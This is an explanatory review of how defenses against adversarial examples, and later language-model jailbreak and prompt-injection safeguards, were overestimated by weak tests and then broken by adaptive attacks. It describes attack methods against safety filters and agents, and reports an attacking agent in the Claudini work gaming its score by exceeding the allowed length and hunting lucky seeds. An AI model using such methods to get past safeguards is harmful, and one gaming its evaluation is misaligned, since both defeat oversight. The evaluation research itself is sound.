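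The remedy is reparameterization. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the preprocessor leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and the loop drops out of the calculation. The attacker searches over z and never has to take a gradient through g.

Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. It replaces each incoming image with the closest picture that G can produce. G is meant to produce only normal digits, so this should remove the adversarial pattern. But Athalye and colleagues found values of z for which G(z) looks like the original image and the classifier still gets it wrong. An ideal Defense-GAN would pass these pictures through unchanged, because G can already produce them.

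The real defense only approximates the closest picture, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. They also used it against PixelDefend, whose designers had dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients would vanish and the attacks would take too much computation. Reparameterization showed what would happen in principle, while BPDA, a cruder method, lowered the measured accuracy of both defenses.

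### k-Winners-Take-All

After 2018, defenders could read exactly how masked gradients had failed. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) concluded that earlier defenses had not gone far enough, because they hid a gradient that attackers could still approximate. They set out to destroy the gradient instead. They asked whether someone could design a network whose "adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated", which is close to a definition of gradient masking.

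Most image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values in a layer to zero and keeps the rest. k-WTA keeps only the k largest values in the entire layer:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2, a layer with the values 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00 outputs 5.00, 3.01 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the last value to 3.02, the output becomes 5.00, 0 and 3.02. A change of 0.02 in one value has made two outputs jump by about 3, and this also changes which neurons win in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer such jumps lie close together, so almost any change to the image crosses one. They explained that the network can still learn smoothly because training adjusts the weights, and the jumps are much sparser as a function of the weights.

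Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail. They knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA, and an approximation in every layer would accumulate errors quickly. Their tests seemed to agree. Ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy with ReLU and 13.1% with k-WTA. For adversarial training the figures were 43.6% and about 50%. (Tramèr and colleagues give the last one as 50.0%.)

Xiao and colleagues also checked for masking by making adversarial examples on other networks and trying them on their own. These did less damage than the gradient attacks, which they took as a good sign. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred examples work well only when the two networks are very similar, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Such examples therefore can't refute a claim of robustness below roughly 50%, and both of the k-WTA claims were in that range. An attack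 that queries the defended model directly could have tested them.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within changes of a tenth of a percent. The gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next.

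Their answer was to estimate the average slope of the whole neighborhood. They scattered 20,000 random points around the image, with a spread σ of 8/255, the usual pixel limit. In its standard form, such an estimate pairs each random change δᵢ with its opposite:

g(x) = (1 / 2nσ²) Σᵢ [ L(x + δᵢ, y) − L(x − δᵢ, y) ] δᵢ

If the loss is higher on one side than on the other, the estimate leans toward that side. Averaged over n = 10,000 pairs, the jumps blur into a slope, as in the comparison of two points on the staircase. (The formula printed in the paper averages gradients instead, but the text speaks of finite differences, and so does a reimplementation in SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*. The text is probably right, because averaging the slopes of the plateaus would miss the jumps between them.)

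After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defense to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack, here by more than 40 points. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jaggedness might create new errors, because the scores jump even where an ordinary network would be confident and correct.

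Masking gradients makes adversarial examples harder to find, but at most this makes an attack take more computation. The attack on k-WTA needed about two million evaluations of the model per image, which is expensive for someone who pays per query. But Xiao and colleagues claimed white-box robustness, and a white-box attacker runs the model on their own hardware. Attackers without access to the model never had its gradients, so masking them makes little difference to those attackers. The 13.1% and 50.0% were claims about the share of images that no attack within the limit could flip, not about how much computation an attack would take.

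### Masking by accident

Few defenders break the gradient as openly as Xiao and colleagues did, and it can also break by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reported zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from ballots. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. A modified loss function solved the problem. Nine years earlier, very large internal scores had protected defensive distillation in much the same way.

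*Keep It Real* (2025) examined defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For a compressor called Hyperprior, it replaced the gradient used by the attack with random noise, and the model looked about as robust as it had with the real gradient. The real gradient was evidently no more useful to the attack than noise, so the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking. But it found robustness gains that it considers genuine in compressors that produce more realistic images.

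The older pattern also persists. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss of a new randomized defense and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when the evaluators fixed the random choices. According to the paper, two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was untrustworthy. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists masking as unsettled. Its examples include defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, where the gradients were computed incorrectly until other researchers fixed the calculation. The review also says that no single procedure covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

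A search for gradient masking can also fail. In November, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values. SPSA was weaker on every type of model but one, and the paper concludes that only that one masks its gradients. This may well be right, but SPSA may have been too weak to reveal masking in the others. It used 16 samples per estimate, or 32 for one type of model, while Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 against k-WTA.

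### Crediting the defense with the attack's failure

The error in all these evaluations has a simple form. For any attack a,

accuracy under a = share of images with no adversarial example + share with one that a fails to find

Only the first term measures robustness. The second measures how poorly the attack searched for adversarial examples, and a defense that masks its gradients makes that term larger. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly says that such defenses target weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. It also argues for treating masking as a matter of degree, which fits the second term because it can be anything from zero to the whole score.

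Robustness accounted for at most 30 points of the 80% accuracy under attack reported for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. At least 50 points came from the attack's failure to find adversarial examples that existed. For k-WTA with adversarial training, robustness accounted for at most 0.16 points of the reported 50%. In both cases, the defenders mistook the attack's failure for robustness in the model. Similarly, a model may fail a task in a dangerous capability evaluation because it cannot do the task or because it needed better elicitation.

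## What made the original attacks and comparisons too weak?

An attack can fail even when the defense leaves the gradient intact, if the attacker stops too soon or follows the gradient of the wrong quantity. A defense can also look better than it is because its designers compared it with a weak baseline.

### Attacks that stopped too soon

One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their doubts over different wrong labels, so that a single change to an image is less likely to fool them all. Nothing in this design masks gradients. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Tramèr and colleagues started from the same attack and improved it bit by bit:

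| Change to the attack (cumulative) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image from random starting points | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack | 0% |

The step size probably mattered so much because it kept PGD from reaching parts of the allowed range. Ten steps of a tenth of the limit can move a pixel value by at most the limit, but the range is twice that wide because the value can go up or down. PGD starts at a random point in the range, so a value that starts near the top can't get to the bottom. This may also explain why, oddly, a version of PGD that starts from the unmodified image tended to do better than PGD itself in the original results. That version starts in the middle of the range, so ten steps are just enough to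 reach either edge.

The designers had run many attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD, so when one fails, the others probably will too. The second attack in the table is quite different because it starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong, then moves toward the original image along the boundary between wrong and right answers.

Too little computation can make even an undefended network look robust. Uesato and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack SPSA on an ordinary image classifier that was 75% accurate without an attack. SPSA lowered its accuracy to 29% with 256 samples per step and to 0% with 8,192. Another gradient-free attack lowered it only to 72% with 256 samples. Someone who tested a new defense with 256 samples could easily have credited the defense for accuracy that an undefended network also keeps. Similarly, capability testers can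 underestimate a model if they give it too few tokens.

Some errors in attack settings are harder to notice. The evaluation of another detector used PGD without the sign function, so the steps shrank along with the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or smaller for a confident classifier. In one test, this version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with a loss whose gradient varies less. Tramèr and colleagues normally see a difference of a few points between the two losses, so this gap led them to read the code.

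An attack can also minimize the wrong distance. Xiao and colleagues claimed that k-Winners-Take-All resists changes within an ℓ∞ limit, but some of their attacks minimized ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives about 1.7. If both changes fool the model, an ℓ2 attack selects the first because its ℓ2 distance is smaller. That change breaks an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, so the test counts the image as robust even though the second change would have worked.

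### Attacks borrowed from elsewhere

Some designers never attacked the defended model directly and relied on examples transferred from another network. The winner of the 2017 defense competition used a denoiser network to clean each image before classifying it. Its designers' "white-box" test used adversarial examples made on the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test, accuracy was 75%, almost the same as with no attack. Because the denoiser is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, Uesato and colleagues could also run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

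Running a transfer attack for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the attack only gets better at fooling the network it was developed on. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if their training started from different random weights. A transferred example may therefore fail only because the two models have different weaknesses.

Reusing an existing attack is risky for a similar reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that they will work poorly on a new one. This applies to adaptive attacks too, because an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense and is no longer adaptive when someone reuses it against a different one.

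ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and fills in the gaps before classifying it. Its designers knew how similar defenses had failed, so they used BPDA to get past the reconstruction step. An adversarially trained version kept about 50% accuracy against this attack. But the attack followed the gradient for only one random set of deletions at a time. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets at each step, and accuracy fell to 32%. The designers had also restarted their attack several times, but restarts are a poor substitute for averaging because each one follows equally unreliable gradients.

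### Losses that reward the wrong thing

A gradient attack raises a loss because the attacker assumes that a higher loss means a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if this assumption always holds. If it doesn't, an attack can reach the highest possible loss and still return an image that the model classifies correctly.

One defense trains a separate detector for each label and answers with the label whose detector gives the highest score. If even that score is low, it rejects the image. Its designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the attacker can choose between two changes:

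| | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Designers' loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 11 | 9 | 9 | cat |
| Second change | 4 | 6 | 6 | dog |

The designers' loss favors the first change, which fails, over the second, which works. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target label t and first maximized its lead over the others:

hₜ(x′) − max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′)

Here hᵢ is the detector's score for label i. With "dog" as the target, the first change gives −2 and the second gives +2. Once the target was ahead, the attackers raised its score further so that the defense wouldn't reject the image. They tried every wrong label, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defense to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

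An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can still succeed. Another defense takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of all three, knowing that this loss was inconsistent, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An attacker can take this kind of shortcut, but when a defender's own attack fails, the loss may be the reason.

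### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed detecting adversarial images by adding random noise to them. Noise usually has little effect on the model's scores for an ordinary image, but it tends to push the scores of an adversarial image back toward the true label. If the model answers y, and zᵢ is its score for another label i, the detector estimates

shift toward i = E[ zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ] + ( z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) )

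where δ is the noise and E is the average over many draws. After standardizing these shifts, it rejects the image if any of them is above a threshold. In the best CIFAR-10 result, it caught 99.1% of PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary images. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They used a method from Carlini and Wagner, who had beaten an earlier randomized detector by averaging the loss over its random choices. The attack used 100 noisy copies of the image at each step and lowered the detection rate to 71.4%, while the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of ordinary images. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

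Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts of the formula separately. The second part is the lead that the model's answer has over label i before the noise, and the first is minus its lead afterward. Some invented numbers show how each attack gives itself away if the threshold is 3:

| Image | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
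| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | 6 |

PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong label, which gives that label an abnormally large lead. An attack that seeks the smallest change barely gets the wrong label ahead, so noise easily reverses the result. The borrowed method of averaging PGD over the noise accounts for the detector's randomness and makes the lead harder for noise to reverse, but its loss still rewards the abnormally large lead that the detector picks up.

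The attacker therefore has to aim for an ordinary level of confidence. Tramèr and colleagues chose an unmodified image xₜ from another class and looked for an allowed change that would give the attacked image x′ the same scores, by minimizing

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. Also averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%. By the detector's measure, the adversarial images now looked more normal than ordinary images, a few of which it still flagged.

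Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a very similar attack, which imitates the average scores of ordinary images with and without noise. The detector, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary images, caught at most 2.2% of these attacks. It caught between 48.8% and 88.2% of attacks that instead averaged the old objective over noise, depending on the amount of noise.

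Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on images from their own attack. It caught 62.7% of them. After they adapted the attack to the new detector, the rate fell to 1.7%. Even a detector that they trained over several rounds, with a fresh attack in each, caught only 2.9% of the final attacks. Whenever a defender changes the defense, an attack adapted to the old version becomes a static attack on the new one.

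### Repeated tries

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) tested a generative classifier. For each possible label, it uses a learned model of how images arise to estimate how likely the image and label are to occur together, then picks the label with the highest estimate. An exact calculation would be too hard, so the classifier averages over ten random draws per label.

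Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking with attacks that don't use the classifier's gradient. On handwritten digits, the most robust version kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD, which uses the gradient, and 79.0% under SPSA, which doesn't. Because PGD worked better, they thought masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. But the check compared two weak attacks, since SPSA does poorly against randomized models and PGD turned out to be far from the best attack.

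Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes to the test images, and after a few thousand tries accuracy on digits had dropped below 50%. They then noticed that the drop came from the repeated tries rather than the changes. When the model classified the same unaltered image repeatedly, it was wrong 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the image until the model made a mistake.

If each try fails with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

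1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try against a randomized defense independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who gets 50 tries has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. If each try has a 10% chance, the figure is over 99%. A threat model for a randomized defense should therefore state how many tries the attacker gets.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same. This is reasonable here for repeated tries on one image, because the model makes fresh random draws each time. A model without randomness would give the same answer all fifty times. The formula can mislead when p is an average over many images. If p is 0.10 for half the images and 0 for the rest, the average is still 5%, but fifty tries per image will produce errors on only about half the images.

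The ensemble described earlier shows how large this effect can be. One run of PGD left 10% of images correctly classified, and three runs left 7%. If each run had a 90% chance of success on every image, independently of the others, three runs would have left 0.1%. Presumably, most of the images that survived the first run were hard for every run.

More draws per label would make the generative classifier steadier but slower. The classifier also had a more basic weakness. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in its estimates varied much between labels. They attacked that term alone, with 100 draws instead of 10, and accuracy fell below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10.

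### Weak comparisons

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues mainly compared their classifier with an undefended network, which it beat by a large margin. That is a low bar, since PGD reduces the accuracy of most undefended networks to almost zero. Someone choosing a defense would want to know whether it beats adversarial training, the best method available.

Roth and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training on unequal terms. Their system, which can also correct the labels of images it flags, classified 92.7% of images correctly under plain PGD, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained network. Plain PGD is a suitable attack on the adversarially trained network, but it ignores the detector in their system. Under their own defense-aware attack, their system classified 56.0% correctly, so its advantage was less than one point even before anyone found a better attack.

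They also compared their 71.4% detection rate with the earlier randomized detector's 2% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both detectors were tested with the same attack method, but Carlini and Wagner had designed it to defeat the earlier one.

When designers add a new component to adversarial training, the component deserves credit only for

accuracy of the combination under its best known attack − accuracy of adversarial training alone under its best known attack

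Mixup Inference, which blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it, seemed to raise the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.5% to about 57%. Its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack that averaged several finished adversarial examples, each produced by an attack that worked badly. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the whole blending process at every step, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network without the defense. They thought a longer attack would probably lower accuracy further. Athalye and colleagues similarly found that PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training.

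Adding a defense to adversarial training can also reduce robustness. With adversarial training, ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under attack, but the same network kept 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All had the same problem. Testing a defense's parts separately can show where any robustness comes from. Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 15% accuracy under the best attack. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked only the classifier, they still couldn't get accuracy below 10%. Most of the small benefit therefore seems to have come from training on damaged images rather than from repairing images at test time.

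### A problem of method

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any test, whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. They call the gap between a model's true risk and its measured risk "obscurity", and argue that it is easier to reason about in advance than robustness is. They suspected several defenses of high obscurity, and stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of each to 10% or less. One detector in their study flags images to which a generative model assigns low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD attacks, but 0% once the attack also optimized for high probability under that model.

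They did not suspect adversarial training, and it held up. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. This is encouraging, but they picked the defenses to illustrate their argument, so the results don't show how often such predictions would be right.

Tramèr and colleagues sorted what had worked for them into six themes, most of which apply to several defenses:

| Theme | Defenses, out of 13 |
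|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter most and target them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack simpler | 6 |
| Make sure the loss is consistent | 5 |
| Try different optimization methods and settings | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

They put simplicity above all six, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. The attack designed for one of the detectors combined four losses, so it would have been hard to tell which one was causing trouble.

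In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", Tramèr et al. ask researchers not to treat their attacks as templates, since for any given attack someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They suspect that earlier papers on broken defenses encouraged copying by presenting only the final, successful attack and not how researchers found it. They therefore describe their own failed attempts as well.

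Motivation probably played a part too. Carlini and colleagues warn that when standard attacks fail, people who have worked hard on a defense find it easy to believe in it, though that is when they most need to start trying to break it. The designers of the thirteen defenses could have done this with tools that already existed. Tramèr and colleagues did use one attack on the ensemble that was newer than the paper proposing that defense, but accuracy had already fallen from 48% to 7% without it. They concluded that the problem was how researchers were using existing tools.

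## Did tests of language-model safeguards repeat the mistakes?

Tests of language-model safeguards largely repeated the mistakes. Through 2025, researchers who proposed protections for language models usually tested them with old attacks. Others then attacked some of these protections directly, and most of those failed. Some of the attacks were jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals. Others were prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

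### Why text is harder to search

Language models read text as tokens (whole words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change text slightly, as they can a pixel. An image attacker can follow the gradient to find changes that help the attack. For text, the gradient describes tiny changes that no real token can make, so the attacker has to round to actual tokens, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. This makes text harder to search than images, even though there are fewer possibilities. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to write 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, while an attacker who can move each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels has about 17³⁰⁷² images to choose from. One standard gradient attack makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to write 20 tokens.

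*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple programs had broken image defenses far more effectively than any person could, but that skilled people working by trial and error routinely outperformed programs at attacking language models.

Success is also harder to recognize, and an attack can fool a program that judges whether an answer is harmful. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program found a trick that raised its score without revealing anything about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

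### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defenses in October 2025. Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others put a filter in front of the model or run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

They used four families of attack and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defense. Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to guide changes to the prompt, as far as discrete text allows. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model practices against the defense, and training adjusts its weights to favor whatever worked. In search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth family consisted of attacks written by people.

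| Approach | Defense | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
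| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ and the Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker switched it to. That accuracy was about the same as an undefended model's. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

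Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks by running a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 scenarios that the search program had also tried, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the program, because the crowd had many independent chances and the program had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

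### From 1% to over 95%

Fixed tests made two of the prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, look much stronger than they were. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads planted instructions while handling simulated email, chat and similar work. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time.

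The breakdown by model complicates both numbers. Each cell below gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search attack:

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

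The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model with no added defense, so Spotlighting accounts for little of the resistance. Spotlighting barely changed the result of either attack on Gemini.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it could not have shown whether either defense did anything. Spotlighting seems to have helped against the search attack, whose success rate fell from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits the other three models better than this one. However, they expect that a larger budget would also raise success against GPT-5 Mini, and results vary a lot between runs of the search.

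### The inherited errors

Nasr and colleagues trace the overestimates to habits that researchers working on image models had already learned to distrust. Many evaluators reuse a fixed set of malicious prompts chosen because they worked on an earlier model. Developers also train models and filters on known attacks, so a low attack success rate may show only that the system recognizes those attacks.

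Other evaluators run an optimization attack but reuse one from earlier work unchanged, which Carlini and colleagues warned against in 2019. Compute budgets also tend to be small, which matters more for text than for images because searching for text attacks is so inefficient. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing for language models strictly worse than it was for images a decade earlier.

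Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already tested eight defenses against adaptive attacks in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases on agents built from two small open models, with full access to the weights. Without defenses, fixed attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. When the attacks were adapted to each defense, they succeeded more than half the time against every combination of defense and agent tested. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but when attacks were optimized to fool both the detector and the agent, it caught only 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. The fixed attacks had therefore been a poor measure of the second agent's vulnerability. These results don't show that the defenses were useless, because adaptive attacks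 might have succeeded even more often without them.

An attacker who adapts usually also makes more attempts, so the effects of adaptation and repetition are easy to confuse. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li kept the scenarios, attacking models and scoring the same and varied only the number of rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within fifteen rounds. But fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, so repetition alone could explain much of the increase.

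*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of revising attacks from the effect of making more attempts by giving two attackers the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, and the other could see the model's responses and revise its attack. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Developers have at least started to acknowledge the problem. *AutoPI* (2026) quotes a recent system card (a developer's safety report on a model), which warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Athalye and colleagues used almost the same words in the title of their 2018 paper.

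### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a program that assembled known components into attacks on 24 image defenses. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The paper still described inventing truly new attacks as out of reach for automation.

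Language-model agents have taken this much further. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the attack algorithm itself. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 started with more than 30 published algorithms and their results, then wrote a new variant, tested it under a fixed compute budget, and repeated this about a hundred times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing algorithm got past the safeguard 48% of the time. The agent's algorithms succeeded 75% of the time in one run and 80% in another.

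A second experiment developed algorithms to make unrelated models produce random tokens. These algorithms still achieved 100% success on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after tuning.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned published methods. They did much worse without the library of earlier attacks, and new ideas were rare. They also cheated. After running out of real improvements, Claude began to exceed the allowed length and search for lucky random seeds. This improved its training score but not its results on unseen targets, so testing on those targets was essential.

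In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated an attack that usually takes only six rounds. In each round, a language model reviews earlier attempts, guesses what kind of defense is present and writes a new injection. It is told how often each attempt worked but never sees the defense. The filter PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached between 49% and 71% against PIGuard, on other models and with a larger budget, and their attacker could also see the filter's confidence scores. Seeing the scores may not have helped much, because when Ma and colleagues gave their attacker similar information, its success rate fell to 23.4%. Its injections had become better at passing the filter, but the agent no longer followed them.

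By late 2026, fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models. Attacks carried over from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. (An attack carried over in this way is static again, however inventive the person who wrote it.)

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues asked in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* whether prompt injection was solved. Their attacker was a group of sixteen agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts, but in only 66% over all 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted them in 1%.

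The attacking model mattered just as much. When Kurakin and colleagues used the older Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted nearly every attack for 150 attempts. An evaluator with only the older model could have reported near-perfect robustness. These figures don't measure how often Argon would do damage in use, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutor also log a health reading. A model might follow that instruction and still refuse to steal a password.

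Tramèr and colleagues' premise that no fixed procedure works against every defense has held up better than their conclusion, because an agent that looks at results and changes its approach isn't a fixed procedure. The agents' lack of originality may not matter much, since Tramèr and colleagues also relied on known tools for their attacks. *Claudini* proposes attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defense. That seems reasonable as long as evaluators don't treat the test as sufficient. When an automated attacker fails, a better one might still succeed, as Argon did where Gemini 3.8 Flash had failed.

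### What held up

Some defenses kept success rates low even in AutoDojo. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
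| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues didn't let it return an existing attack unchanged. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the relevant one.

DataFilter and PIGuard try to remove malicious text, while the last four defenses limit what the agent can do. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model reads outside text but can't use any tools. Fixed rules then check where the information in each action came from. Even a persuasive planted instruction can therefore do little. Across five models, neither attack succeeded against CaMeL more than 1.8% of the time.

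Like a certificate for an image classifier, the protection holds only if the rules are right, and it can make the agent much less useful. CaMeL more than halved the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed. It also works poorly for some requests. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent can't plan before it reads the list.

ROPE seems to offer a better trade-off, but most of its developers also worked on AutoDojo, and the attack had only six rounds. An independent attack with more resources would be a stronger test.

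Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL because their attacks would certainly fail in most of the scenarios they selected. Their success against all twelve defenses they tested therefore applies to defenses that rely on a model to recognize or ignore malicious text.

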